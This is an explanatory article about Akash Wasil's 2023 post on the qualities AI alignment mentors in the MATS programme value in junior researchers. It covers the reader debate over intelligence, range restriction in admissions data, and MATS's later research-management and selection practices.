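# "Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers" (Akash Wasil, 2023)

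## Whom did Wasil interview, and what did the mentors say they valued?

In *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers*, Akash Wasil (2023) reported what seven established AI alignment researchers admired in the newcomers they supervised, and what they found missing. Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Wasil sorted the answers into five groups. Three concern how a person works: staying cheerful and persistent when research goes nowhere, finding help when stuck, and explaining one's work briefly. The other two are a well-developed view of how advanced AI could go wrong, and skill with machine learning and language models. The list does not include raw intelligence or academic credentials, which newcomers tended to worry about.

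Wasil published the post, which is about a page long, on 14 February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers publish and argue. His account there is now named Orpheus16. A day later he included the post in *Leveling Up* (2023), his selection of advice for people with up to about two years in the field. All seven interviewees had taught in the same training programme.

### The programme

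The programme was MATS, which then stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. People called it SERI MATS after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran it with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It paired scholars, who wanted to become alignment researchers, with mentors, who already were.

When SERI opened applications for the summer of 2022, each mentor supplied the selection questions for their own applicants. Successful applicants were to spend four weeks reading about a research agenda, part-time and online, and then two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. If the trial went well, they would move on to eight weeks of intensive research in Berkeley, California. Scholars received $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 for the last. MATS, in *Summer 2022*, counts 31 scholars and seven mentors in that round, an average of more than four scholars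 per mentor.

In May 2023 MATS described its median scholar as a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and said a tenth of its scholars were undergraduates. Johannes Treutlein, a scholar in the summer of 2022, worked under Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to MATS's profile *Johannes Treutlein*, their work led to a joint paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models*, and Treutlein published a follow-up at a conference in 2023.

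SERI considered mentors' time the scarcest resource. It preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one, so the mentors Wasil interviewed were comparing people who had already passed a demanding filter. In its announcement for the following winter's round, SERI told applicants to expect one or two hours a week with their mentor, plus Slack messages, during eight weeks of full-time work. That is 8 to 16 hours of conversation for 320 hours of research. The mentor chose the first direction, and SERI expected the scholar to develop an independent one over the eight weeks. Much of what the mentors told Wasil is about the work scholars do outside these meetings.

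### Wasil and his interviews

Wasil did the interviews as a contractor for MATS, though he wrote that the views in the post were his own and not necessarily the organisation's. His background was in clinical psychology rather than machine learning. As a PhD student at the University of Pennsylvania, he worked on programmes that use technology to promote mental health, according to TechCongress' *Akash Wasil*. He has since moved into AI policy and national security. Lawfare's *Akash Wasil* lists him as a senior research associate at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

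Wasil interviewed seven current or former mentors, who talked mainly about the summer and autumn cohorts of 2022. He published three of his questions as samples. The first asked who the mentor's most promising scholars had been and what made them stand out. The second asked which important qualities or skills most MATS scholars lacked. The third asked what the mentor's own scholars had most lacked and what would have given their work more impact. Two of the three questions are about shortcomings, which helps to explain why so much of the post describes scholars who struggled. Wasil did not mention motivation, mental health or social skills in any of the three.

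Wasil does not name the seven mentors he interviewed, print transcripts, explain how he chose them or count how many made each point. The summer round also had seven mentors, but Wasil drew on the autumn cohort too, so these are not necessarily the same people. He does not present the order of the list as a ranking. His wording gives only a rough sense of how common each view was. He attributes the remarks on perseverance to "mentors" without qualification, those on language-model skill and communication to "some mentors", and two remarks about learning to think about AI safety to a single mentor each.

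### The five qualities

Wasil's first heading is "endurance, happiness, & perseverance". The mentors said that many scholars lost heart when they could not quickly come up with a promising research direction, or when they had explored one or two that didn't work out. The most promising scholars stayed energetic, curious and relentless even when they had no clear direction.

This was a lot to ask in alignment research, which SERI considered "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet settled on common problems and methods. SERI backed many different agendas so that they would not all fail together. Dead ends in the first month are ordinary in such a field. A scholar who takes one as a sign that they lack ability can lose a large part of an eight-week stay, and a mentor who is there for an hour or two a week may not notice until the time has gone. Wasil mentions happiness only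 in the heading, but he presumably means that people in good spirits find it easier to keep going.

"Hustle + resourcefulness" is about what a person does when stuck. Many scholars did not know what to do, but the promising ones read related work, emailed people, looked for a relevant Discord server (a group chat, often open to the public), browsed Twitter, and contacted other scholars and safety researchers. The mentors seldom saw this, even though it takes no special talent.

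Wasil adds two social sub-points here. One is the ability to ask for help. Many scholars wasted a lot of time trying to work things out alone, while the most promising found another scholar, or a researcher elsewhere in Berkeley, who could help them. Mentors had a selfish reason to like this, since it saved them time. In *Advice I found helpful in 2022*, published in January 2023, Wasil recommended regularly thinking about whom one could learn from and then messaging them, and he credited a friend and the MATS mentors he had interviewed. He guessed that the habit could more than triple how fast people learn and find opportunities, but cautioned that nobody owes a stranger a reply.

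The other sub-point is learning from peers. The mentors said that many scholars rarely interacted with others in their stream (the group working on one research agenda) or in the wider programme. Some of the best scholars built mutually helpful relationships. SERI had promoted shared housing and offices as a way to produce new ideas, and by May 2023 MATS was reporting that scholars had far more contact with their peers than with their mentors, so scholars who worked alone missed most of the help available.

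The third quality is "strong & concrete models of AI safety". A model here is a researcher's own picture of how advanced AI could go wrong and what research would help, not a machine-learning model. "AI might not share our values" is too vague to count as a strong one. A concrete model would specify what in a system's training produces the bad behaviour, why nobody catches it in time, and what a researcher could find out that would change the outcome. At a winter retreat in Berkeley, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked Wasil to explain how AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, and Wasil says his answer was weak.

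The mentors agreed that such models are important and hard to acquire, but they differed on how to acquire them. Some said it takes conversations with people who have good models and a lot of time spent trying to solve problems. Others emphasized thinking about the problem for oneself at length. One mentor said that the best way is to work closely with a mentor who already has such a model, and that there is no good substitute for talking to mentors. Mentors also said that reading is undervalued. One had read "everything on Paul's blog" and found it very valuable, referring to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has written at length about how he thinks through the problem.

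These accounts are partly compatible, since a person can do all four things, but they suggest different ways to spend a free week: reading Christiano's archive, talking to people or thinking alone. SERI designed the programme on the view that working one-to-one with a mentor is the quickest way to learn to do this research, and that a reading list alone serves many people worse. The mentor who saw no substitute for mentors in effect agreed with the organisers. Those who recommended solitary thinking had a point that MATS also took up later, when it told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning they should absorb a mentor's model without simply adopting it.

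The fourth quality is "ML and LLM expertise", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Some mentors valued machine-learning skill, long experience of playing around with language models, and good intuitions about prompt engineering, which means wording an input so that the model gives a useful output. Wasil describes no typical failing here. He found the preference unsurprising because it was strongest among mentors who researched large language models themselves. Those mentors need someone who can run the experiments, while a mentor working on the mathematics of goal-directed behaviour needs other skills. Of all the qualities listed, this one depends most plainly on the mentor, and a scholar could find out how much it mattered by reading the description of the mentor's stream before applying.

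The last quality is research communication, in the narrow sense of quickly explaining to a mentor what one has done and what is holding one up. Some mentors felt that their limited time in meetings would have been more useful if scholars had been succinct, picked out the most important points and done more of the "leading/steering" themselves. When a mentor has only an hour or two a week, a long account of the scholar's work leaves little time for the mentor to help.

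### An invented example

Wasil gives no case histories, so this example is invented. Lena, a scholar, has come to Berkeley to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever users seem to believe. Her mentor first suggests training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to detect when an answer shifts towards the user's opinion. After two weeks she discovers that the probe detects only whether the prompt contains phrases like "I think". She then tries to train the tendency out of a small model. In week three she repeats the training from different random starting points, and the results vary more between runs than between the trained and untrained models. Both directions have failed, and she has five weeks left.

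At this point, Lena perseveres by continuing to work rather than spending the fourth week wondering whether she belongs in the field. She writes half a page on each failure while the details are fresh, and she goes home at a reasonable hour. From the first failure, she learns that a measure of sycophancy has to separate the presence of an opinion from its influence on the answer, which is worth knowing whatever she does next.

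Lena then looks for help before the next mentor meeting. She reads two papers on how probes can mislead, emails one of the authors a specific question, and asks around the office. A scholar from another stream has had the same problem and shows her a control, which is to add opinions irrelevant to the question. In return, Lena checks his training code. The exchange takes an afternoon and doesn't require the mentor's time.

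Lena's model of AI safety helps her decide what to use the control for. She worries that people will come to rely on AI systems to check work they cannot check themselves, and that a sycophantic system will then approve their mistakes. If that is the danger, the case to study is a user who is wrong and cannot tell, which neither of her failed projects looked at. Her third direction is therefore to find out whether a model agrees with wrong opinions more often when the question is too hard for the user to check.

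Lena has spent enough time with language models to run a quick test first, where someone new to them might start another training run. She takes thirty questions with known answers, some easy and some hard, and writes three versions of each, one with no opinion from the user, one with a wrong opinion and one with an irrelevant opinion. She reads the replies herself. She knows that small changes in wording can swing a model's answers, so she tries several phrasings before she believes any difference. After a day she has a fair idea whether there is an effect worth explaining.

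The evening before the meeting, she sends her mentor one page. She describes each failure in two sentences, reports the result from the thirty questions, and asks whether she should spend the next two weeks on the new question or on repairing the probe with the control she has just learned about. In the meeting, she spends five minutes on the page and most of the hour on that decision. If she had recounted her three weeks in order, the decision would have come up just as the mentor was leaving. She also asks who else has worked on this. Before they finish, she says what she will have done by next week and what result would make her drop the idea.

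Lena's page also gives her most of a draft of the research plan that MATS, by the spring of 2023, required one month into the Berkeley phase. The plan had to cover the danger the scholar was targeting, how the project would help, and a schedule of outputs and deadlines. Wasil likes such documents too. In his January advice he suggested that a written note could replace many half-hour meetings, though he credited that tip to a friend and not to the mentors.

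### What Wasil made of the answers

Wasil closed the post with four observations. He was surprised by how often mentors brought up social skills, mental health and motivation. Given his training in clinical psychology, he wondered whether he had unintentionally been "fishing" for such answers. But he reported that even when he asked very open-ended questions, these topics were often among the first three things mentors listed. The three sample questions he published fit that account, but they are limited evidence.

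Wasil also thought it plausible that general training would help, such as lessons on what to do when stuck on a problem, how to find solutions through one's network, when and how to ask for help, how to stay motivated while lost, how to lead a meeting with a mentor, and how to look after one's mental health. Little of this is specific to alignment. MATS had already begun to move in this direction. After the rounds the mentors were describing, it added a scholar support team and research workshops for the winter 2022-23 cohort.

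Wasil's third observation is that the mentors talked about different things from the ones junior people thought they were missing. Junior people often told him that they were not smart enough, were not geniuses, or did not have a PhD. He interviewed the mentors but knew the juniors' worries from ordinary conversation, so the evidence for the two groups is not of the same kind. Readers also soon asked whether the mentors were just being polite about intelligence.

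Wasil considered many of the qualities highly malleable and all of them at least somewhat so, though he did not attribute this view to the mentors. He hoped that readers would come away with specific skills to work on instead of concluding that they could never be good researchers. He added that many great researchers fall short on at least one or two of the five qualities.

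## Were the mentors describing intelligence in politer words, and can the qualities be learned?

Wasil contrasted junior people, who worried about not being smart enough, with mentors, who talked about perseverance and asking for help. One of the first commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the two groups also differ in what they can comfortably say. A junior person who says "I'm not smart enough" sounds modest, but a mentor who says the better scholars were smarter is calling the others less smart, and may avoid saying so even if it is true. The commenter thought readers should allow for this, but didn't think it explained the whole difference.

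Wasil agreed that there are polite ways to call someone smart, such as praising their reasoning, judgement or research taste (a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing). But he said he had listened for such remarks and rarely heard them. The closest quality that mentors often mentioned was having strong and concrete models of AI safety, which he thought one could loosely translate as "having better and smarter thoughts about alignment".

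Another commenter replied that qualities two to five on the list (everything except perseverance) correlate fairly strongly with being smart. Mentors may be seeing the same differences that a junior person would attribute to intelligence, and giving them other names. The commenter gave no evidence for the correlation. It is plausible for technical skill and good models of AI safety, but less obviously so for resourcefulness, since many clever people stay stuck for a week rather than email someone for help. Even if the correlation holds, the qualities can still be useful as advice, because someone can learn to write a one-page update without becoming cleverer.

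The omission of perseverance matters because mentors often named motivation and mental health among the first things they valued, so the politeness theory explains some of the most prominent answers least well. The mentors also weren't especially polite, since they said that scholars wasted time, got discouraged and used meetings badly. But people find it easier to criticise habits than ability. Mentors had also helped to choose these scholars, so calling them not bright enough would have meant admitting to a poor choice.

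The wording of the questions could also have kept intelligence out of the answers. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wasil listed four questions that he asked nearly every AI safety researcher he talked to. One was what qualities they looked for in promising researchers, "beyond general intelligence". If he put that question to the MATS mentors, we could conclude nothing from their not mentioning intelligence. The three sample questions he published from the MATS interviews don't exclude intelligence, but he may have asked others that did. The earlier wording suggests that Wasil assumed researchers look for intelligence and wanted to know what else they look for.

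### Bowman's hiring preference

Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher who had supervised and trained others for about eight years, commented on 15 February 2023, the day after the post appeared. He said the mismatch Wasil described was real and was his biggest frustration with efforts to bring people into alignment. He thought much of the research then under way, and even more of the hard-to-fill jobs, depended far more on the five qualities than on intelligence in the "genius" sense.

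Bowman put this as a choice between two candidates. The first is at the 90th percentile on two or three of the five qualities. The second is at or below the 70th percentile on all of them, but has either a world-class result in the international mathematics or informatics olympiad or a verified IQ of 160, which about one person in 30,000 reaches. He would "pretty much always" hire the first.

He added that some formal and theoretical areas of alignment very likely do need to recruit mostly for something like genius. His claim also applied only to the people who tend to be interested in machine-learning alignment research, all of whom he assumed could get above-average grades in a science or engineering degree at a top-100 university if they tried.

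Bowman's comment is better evidence against the politeness theory than anything the mentors told Wasil. He was comparing hypothetical candidates, so he had no one's feelings to protect, and he named raw intelligence and ranked it lower. But his comment is still one supervisor's stated preference, with no record of how his hires turned out. It is also weak evidence about people who would struggle with the degree, because he left them out of the comparison.

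### Ability among people who have already been selected

The problem goes beyond Bowman's assumption about grades, because mentors could only describe scholars who had already been selected. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, from May 2023, states that mentors generally "select highly technically capable scholars" who already work in AI or machine learning. The programme's ideal applicant had done technical research before, preferably at postgraduate level. When everyone in a group is able, differences in ability explain less of who does well in it, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

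An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that ability and research performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants to a programme. The programme selects on ability, so that the spread of ability among those it admits (the standard deviation) is half what it was among applicants. Write r for the original correlation and u for the ratio of the new spread to the old one. If performance rises in a straight line with ability, and the other influences on it vary as much as before, the correlation among those admitted is

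r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r and u both at 0.5, this is 0.25 divided by the square root of 0.8125, or about 0.28.

The formula follows from splitting performance into two parts, one due to ability and the other due to everything else, such as luck, mood and the choice of project. Selection narrows the spread of the first part but not the second. Ability accounts for 25% of the variance in performance among applicants (the square of 0.5), but only about 8% among admitted scholars, whose spread in ability is half as wide. An extra unit of ability still helps a scholar just as much, but mentors see fewer large differences in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, admitting only the top quarter of applicants is enough to halve its spread.

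A mentor could therefore believe that ability matters most at admission and still honestly tell Wasil that the best scholars stood out for their persistence. The interviews cannot show that ability is unimportant for getting in. They are also weak evidence that mentors were hiding something, since a frank mentor with four or five able scholars might have given the same answers.

MATS (2026) has since found a similar pattern in a review of its admissions, which looked at CodeSignal, a coding test that applicants take. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives the detailed results for three recent cohorts. A randomly chosen accepted applicant has a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among the scholars who got in, the correlations between coding score and the mentor's later rating were −0.11,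 −0.18 and 0.02.

MATS took this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight. Range restriction is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the formula shrinks a positive correlation without bringing it to zero or below. The test may measure little that mentors care about. Or applicants admitted despite weak coding scores may have had other strengths that showed in their research. In that case, coding ability could matter a good deal and still look irrelevant among the people admitted.

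A second comparison used a work test from outside the programme. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round, and about 600 reached the last stage on its empirical track. Of these, 87 completed a five-hour engineering task for a research stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between their overall application scores and their results on the task, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. MATS warned of "severe range restriction", since all 87 had already passed several cutoffs, and expected the correlation among all applicants to be higher.

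### Does a PhD teach these things?

If the qualities are not just intelligence, people may be able to learn them. Wasil suggested general training in things like getting unstuck, asking for help and staying motivated. Dunning K., a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, wrote that these are among the main things people learn, or at least have to deal with, in an AI PhD, though Dunning K. was not doing one. A commenter on LessWrong had the same impression and asked Bowman whether it was right. This commenter wasn't sure that a PhD is the most efficient way to learn such things, but liked that it offers a blueprint to follow.

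Bowman mostly agreed, but called it "messy". PhD programmes nudge students towards these skills in many ways, he wrote, and people with PhDs are much stronger than average at most of them. But he didn't think it obvious that a PhD is anywhere near the ideal way to learn them, or that everyone who finishes one has learned them. He was most doubtful about mental health and motivation. Even in a more supportive lab than most, he said, students often face stressful and confusing situations without much help, and those who find their way through get the degree.

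That description fits a programme that filters for persistence just as well as one that teaches it. If the students who cannot stay motivated drop out, the graduates will be more persistent than average even if the programme has taught them nothing. Telling the two apart would require measuring the same students at the start and at the end, including those who left, and nobody in the discussion had such figures.

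One former PhD student reported learning to do everything on Wasil's list only in the few months after leaving the PhD, though much of the learning drew on experiences from it. Some distance from the PhD may have helped. Another commenter, who had not done a PhD, doubted that traditional teaching could convey any of these skills and expected that people have to work most of them out themselves. A good mentor or a helpful office-mate might still speed up the learning.

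The strongest testimony that people can change came from a commenter who agreed with Wasil that the qualities are fairly malleable. This person estimated that a year earlier they had been about two standard deviations less relentless and motivated in research, and about one standard deviation lower on hustle and resourcefulness. Two standard deviations is a very large change for one year, roughly the distance from the middle of a bell curve to the 98th percentile, but this is one person's estimate of their own past self. The commenter also said they would have named motivation as their main problem back then, rather than a lack of intelligence, so at least one junior researcher's worries had matched the mentors' complaints.

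The programme itself provides little evidence that these qualities can be learned. According to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the 123 alumni who responded to its survey mostly credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV, and fewer credited it with developing their skills directly. People are not always good at noticing what they have learned, and alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer a survey. Still, the result doesn't particularly support the hope that a few months in such a programme will make someone a more resourceful researcher.

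### How much should a scholar read?

Reading is the most straightforward habit the mentors recommended, but the commenters disagreed even about that. The commenter who had become much more motivated was consistently surprised by how little people in the MATS cohorts read. As a graduate student, they had read one or two papers a day "in decent detail", which took an hour or more, and they still read three to five a week. They recommended reading a lot more, especially in neighbouring fields, and said it also improves how people communicate their research.

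Another reader objected that reading one or two papers a day in detail would leave time for little else, and wondered whether practice would make it faster. This reader and whoever recommended it may mean different things by "in detail". An hour a day allows 30 to 60 minutes per paper, which is enough to follow the argument and examine the main result closely, but seldom enough to check the method. Over eight weeks of full-time research, an hour each working day adds up to 40 hours, an eighth of the total. A scholar can spare that much time for reading overall, but can't spend an eighth of the time on each paper that looks relevant.

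People also disagreed about what to read. A mentor had praised Paul Christiano's blog to Wasil, but Christiano has three. The commenter who read so many papers had read all three blogs and did not recommend doing so. This person thought that the benefit falls off steeply after the first one or two dozen posts, and that coursework or the main results in one's own area would probably be worth far more. Another commenter, fairly sure of being the mentor Wasil had quoted, then explained that the remark referred only to the blog on AI alignment.

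### What seven interviews cannot support

Wasil worried that he was "fishing" for mentions of motivation and mental health, but he says both came up early even when his questions were open-ended. That answers the charge that he prompted mentors to bring them up. However, he also chose which follow-up questions to ask, which remarks to keep and how to group them, and an interviewer with a background in mathematics might have drawn a different list from the same conversations.

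The list doesn't show how many of the seven mentors valued each quality, so a reader cannot tell whether a quality impressed six of them or two. The qualities valued also differ between research areas. When MATS examined how streams ranked applicants in 2026, those working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) put heavy weight on mathematics and research skills, while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. If most of the seven mentors came from one area, their list could fit other areas badly.

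Mentors may also be unable to separate the qualities as neatly as the list does. MATS now asks them to rate scholars on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS reports that a single factor, "overall quality", explains 60% to 70% of the variation in these ratings. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a scholar rates them higher on everything. If the mentors of 2022 judged in the same way, some of their praise for a scholar's energy or clear thinking reflected how well the scholar's project had gone. Success also makes people cheerful, so the scholars whom mentors remember as the best may have stayed energetic because they were succeeding, rather than the other way round.

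How well a researcher does depends a lot on things other than personal qualities. In the same three cohorts, everything that MATS could measure in an application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings, according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. MATS attributed a lot of the rest to what happened after admission, such as the project and the fit between scholar and mentor. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an essay published nine days before Wasil's post, draws on its author's experience to argue that people who do poorly in one role may do well in a very similar one. The author twice applied for an internship at OpenAI and was rejected both times without an interview, but went on to work in alignment.

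Asking peers for help saves mentors time, and so do some of the other qualities. A scholar who has them may well do better research too, but a mentor would enjoy working with them even if their research were no better. A slow student who needed three hours of explanation a week could easily have made a poor impression, even if they then had an important idea.

Wasil didn't compare the mentors' impressions with the scholars' work after the programme, so he couldn't tell which scholars went on to do the best research. MATS has since started to follow applicants up by linking their applications to later publications. Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record most consistently predicted both mentors' ratings and whether the applicant later published. A publication record is closer to the credentials junior people worried about than to anything on Wasil's list, although it may itself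 reflect years of persistence. Reviewers' scores for research independence, which is closer to what Wasil's mentors praised, also seemed to help predict mentors' ratings in the two cohorts for which MATS had those scores.

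## Did the post change how programmes support researchers or what applicants are told?

There is little sign that the post changed either. Three later posts link to it, and none of them examines what the mentors said. A March 2023 digest of seven months of forum discussion about AI safety lists Wasil's post without comment among nine resources for getting into the field. In May 2023, Ryan Kidd of MATS linked to the post in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, which responds to the concern that such programmes grow the field too quickly. Kidd describes how MATS trains and supports its scholars but does not discuss Wasil's interviews.

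The third link comes from *A model of research skill* (L Rudolf L, 2024), an essay on what makes research hard. Its reading list has a heading for advice to new alignment researchers, where Wasil's post would fit. But L Rudolf L based the essay's argument on separate interviews with researchers and on experience as a MATS scholar.

MATS's own advice to applicants does not mention the post either. It refers them to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, LessWrong, reading lists from several other groups and a post on building aptitudes. Wasil's post may still have helped individual readers, since a scholar who read it and began emailing strangers for help would have had no reason to cite it.

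### What MATS had already changed

Wasil noted in the post that MATS had given the winter 2022-23 cohort a community manager, regular networking events and help from a group of alumni, in addition to the scholar support team and the research workshops. These changes address much of what the mentors complained about, but the post cannot have caused them because they came before it.

The interviews could have changed how MATS supported researchers or what it told applicants. Wasil was working for MATS when he did them, and he had done at least some by January 2023, so staff may have heard the complaints weeks or months before they appeared on LessWrong. Wasil does not say whether they did, or whether it affected their plans. Staff had also just run two cohorts, so they probably already knew that some scholars got stuck.

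### From scholar support to research management

Scholar support consisted of optional one-to-one meetings with MATS staff about research planning, career planning, productivity and communication. Staff took over some jobs that mentors would otherwise do, such as brainstorming, setting goals, settling conflicts between scholars and listening to scholars talk through problems. They also reminded scholars of their commitments and helped them get more out of their meetings with mentors.

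The staff did not usually meet the mentors, though. Two scholars with the same mentor could also have different support staff, so nobody was well placed to notice if both were struggling with the same unclear instructions.

In autumn 2023 MATS tried another arrangement with one mentor, Ethan Perez, whose scholars were continuing their projects after the main programme. A staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each scholar, asking how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, whether their use of computing power or need for it had changed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The staff member then summarised the answers in a weekly report for him. Perez said these reports provided almost all of the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and he wished they had started sooner.

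MATS called this research management and made it the main form of support in winter 2023-24, when it had 63 scholars. Of the 56 who completed the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The median scholar and the median mentor each estimated getting 10% more done because of research management.

MATS also asked about productive hours, and the answers are hard to reconcile with the 10%. The research phase lasted ten weeks, so at 40 hours a week, 10% would be about 40 hours of work, but the median scholar reported gaining ten. Both estimates could be right if research managers mainly helped people pick better tasks, which would make their work more valuable without adding many hours. Scholars may also have written 10% simply because it is a comfortable number. The average gain was 21 hours, about twice the median, so some scholars reported gaining far more than most.

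MATS also asked scholars and mentors how large a grant would be worth as much to them as all the research management meetings. The median was $1,000 for scholars and $3,000 for mentors, though only about 15 mentors answered.

All of these figures are self-reports, and there was no control group. People had to imagine the same ten weeks without a staff member they had come to know and, judging by their comments, often liked. A better test would have given research managers to a random half of the scholars and had someone assess everyone's work without knowing who had one. That would have been awkward to arrange, and MATS had reason to think the service was useful. The survey shows that people valued research management, but not how much it improved their research.

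The comments give a better idea of what the meetings were for. When a research manager asked one scholar what was slowing their work down, the scholar realised it was an almost constant lack of sleep. Another had been putting things off, so the research manager encouraged them to start and then checked that they had. Someone who was working alone and already had research experience did not think the meetings were a great use of time. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% thought that person could use more research experience.

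MATS also asked whether mentors could have done the research managers' job. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the value, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably or certainly have supported them better. These answers are a reasonable argument for having research managers even if their effect is modest, because mentors' time is harder to replace.

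The community manager, who offered emotional support and referrals to health services, helped fewer people. Two thirds of scholars met the manager only once, and the median scholar gained no productive hours. A few gained a lot, including one who was overworking until the manager told them to take a break. Several others said they were glad someone was there. The answers suggest that serious trouble affected a minority of the cohort, so an average would mostly hide it.

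MATS has kept research management. According to MATS, every scholar now has a dedicated research manager who helps them scope their project, make steady progress and remove obstacles. Research managers also help scholars prepare for meetings with mentors, which can be as short as half an hour a week.

### Asking for help from someone who evaluates you

The mentors in Wasil's post admired scholars who asked for help, but mentors also help decide what happens to those scholars next. In winter 2023-24, MATS mentors rated each scholar halfway through the programme, including on how strongly they believed the scholar should receive further support. MATS then used mentors' endorsements, grades for a written research plan and success in finding outside funding to choose who could stay for the four-month extension. It had accepted 36 of the 50 applicants by the time it published its results. Grantmakers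 outside the programme may also ask mentors for their opinion.

A scholar who has made no progress by the fourth week therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it. MATS acknowledged this, writing that scholars "can feel disincentivized from revealing problems". A mentor who admires people for asking might well think better of a scholar who admits to being stuck, but the scholar cannot be sure of that after three or four meetings. The risk also depends on the problem. Asking how to fix a training run carries little risk, while telling a mentor that one has stopped believing in the project, or can't get out of bed, could do the scholar serious harm.

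This casts some doubt on the mentors' interpretation. Some of the scholars who seemed to waste time working alone may have been able to ask for help but decided it was safer not to. Lessons on when and how to ask would do little for them, because they lack someone to ask who has no say in their future.

Other scholars come closest to being such people, and the mentors praised those who turned to their peers. In winter 2023-24, half of the scholars who did not rate mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS chose their peers instead. Researchers elsewhere in Berkeley are riskier to turn to, because any of them might later be hiring.

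MATS originally addressed this by having support staff who did not evaluate anyone, so scholars could bring them problems they would not take to their mentors. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd called this "air-gapping", after the practice of keeping a computer off all networks to prevent leaks. The separation was never complete, because support staff met with MATS's leadership, which made the final decisions about the extension. But support staff seldom met with mentors, and scholars could skip their meetings with support staff.

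Research management solved one part of the problem and made another part worse. Everyone has a research manager by default, so nobody has to decide whether asking for one will look weak. But the research manager reports to the mentor, so mentors can learn things their scholars have not told them, which air-gapping was supposed to prevent. One mentor liked having a check on anything important that a scholar had not mentioned directly. Another heard about small problems and dissatisfaction early enough to deal with them at the next meeting, and would otherwise have caught them much later or not at all.

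Scholars often benefit when their research manager passes on what they say to their mentor. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after receiving feedback this way, which would have been harder for the scholars to give in person. But scholars may answer "What are your main bottlenecks?" more cheerfully if they know their mentor will hear the answer.

MATS had said beforehand that staff would summarise scholars' problems for mentors only with the scholars' consent. This does protect scholars, but only partly, because a mentor who receives three full reports and one thin one may wonder about the fourth scholar. It would help to let scholars read each report before it goes out. MATS also said it was important to keep the community manager's work separate from evaluation "when appropriate". Some scholars trusted their research managers, and one described theirs as someone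 they could safely talk to about dilemmas and confusions. Scholars who did not feel safe had less reason to say so in a survey run by MATS itself.

### What applicants have had to show

MATS describes what it wants from applicants in different terms from those Wasil's mentors used. In winter 2023-24 it looked for depth, breadth and research taste. Depth meant technical ability and a thorough understanding of one specialist area. Breadth meant knowing the field's organisations and research agendas and having useful tools from other subjects. Taste included a sense of when to drop a line of work. The ideal applicant also had research experience, as much background in alignment as an introductory course provides, and a wish to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

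Of MATS's three criteria, depth overlaps with the machine-learning expertise that some mentors mentioned to Wasil, and breadth with their view that reading is undervalued. Taste is not on his list. Perseverance, resourcefulness and asking for help, which take up much of the post, are not among MATS's criteria.

One likely reason is that these qualities are hard to test in an application. Finding out whether someone stays curious after two failed projects takes weeks, while a programming test can be marked in minutes. MATS began using the CodeSignal coding test in the winter 2023-24 round. It could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to choose who took one. Of the scholars MATS accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS then bought enough tests to screen everyone applying to mentors who needed engineers.

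One mentor, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, took 30 people into about a month of remote training that ended with a two-week research project in pairs. He chose ten of them for the main programme, mostly based on that project. This let him see what people did when they got stuck and how they worked with a partner, but few mentors would spend that much time on every applicant.

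MATS assessed two more of Wasil's qualities after admission. Alumni marked each scholar's research plan out of 100, with 20 marks for the danger the project addressed and 40 for the explanation of how the work would reduce that danger, so 60 marks went to what Wasil called strong and concrete models of AI safety. The second quality was communication. Scholars gave a ten-minute talk, which the audience marked, but a mentor from that winter still described one or two scholars as "hidden talents" who would be great researchers if something like communication were not blocking them.

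By 2026, MATS was accepting about 4% to 7% of applicants. In its guide to getting in, MATS asks for commitment to its mission, a research record or relevant competence, and credible references. Mentors want evidence that an applicant can learn quickly, do strong research and produce meaningful results. MATS advises people to join research programmes, improve their engineering, practise coding problems and publish what they find. For the latest round, applicants to the empirical track take one or two standard tests, which MATS says cover research taste and technical implementation.

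In the summer 2026 round, MATS also combined its assessments of empirical applicants into a single score, weighting research skills at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Before weighting, it multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it was distant.

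Suppose each part is marked out of ten and an applicant scores eight for research skills in a distant field. The multiplier reduces the eight to 4.8, which lowers the overall score by 1.6 points. Raising the soft skills mark from zero to ten would add only 1.5. Whichever qualities on Wasil's list count as soft skills, they could not make up for having done research in a distant field.

A research record can reflect persistence, though, and a referee who watched an applicant work can describe how they behaved when a project went wrong.

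## Do mentors and employers still look for the same qualities?

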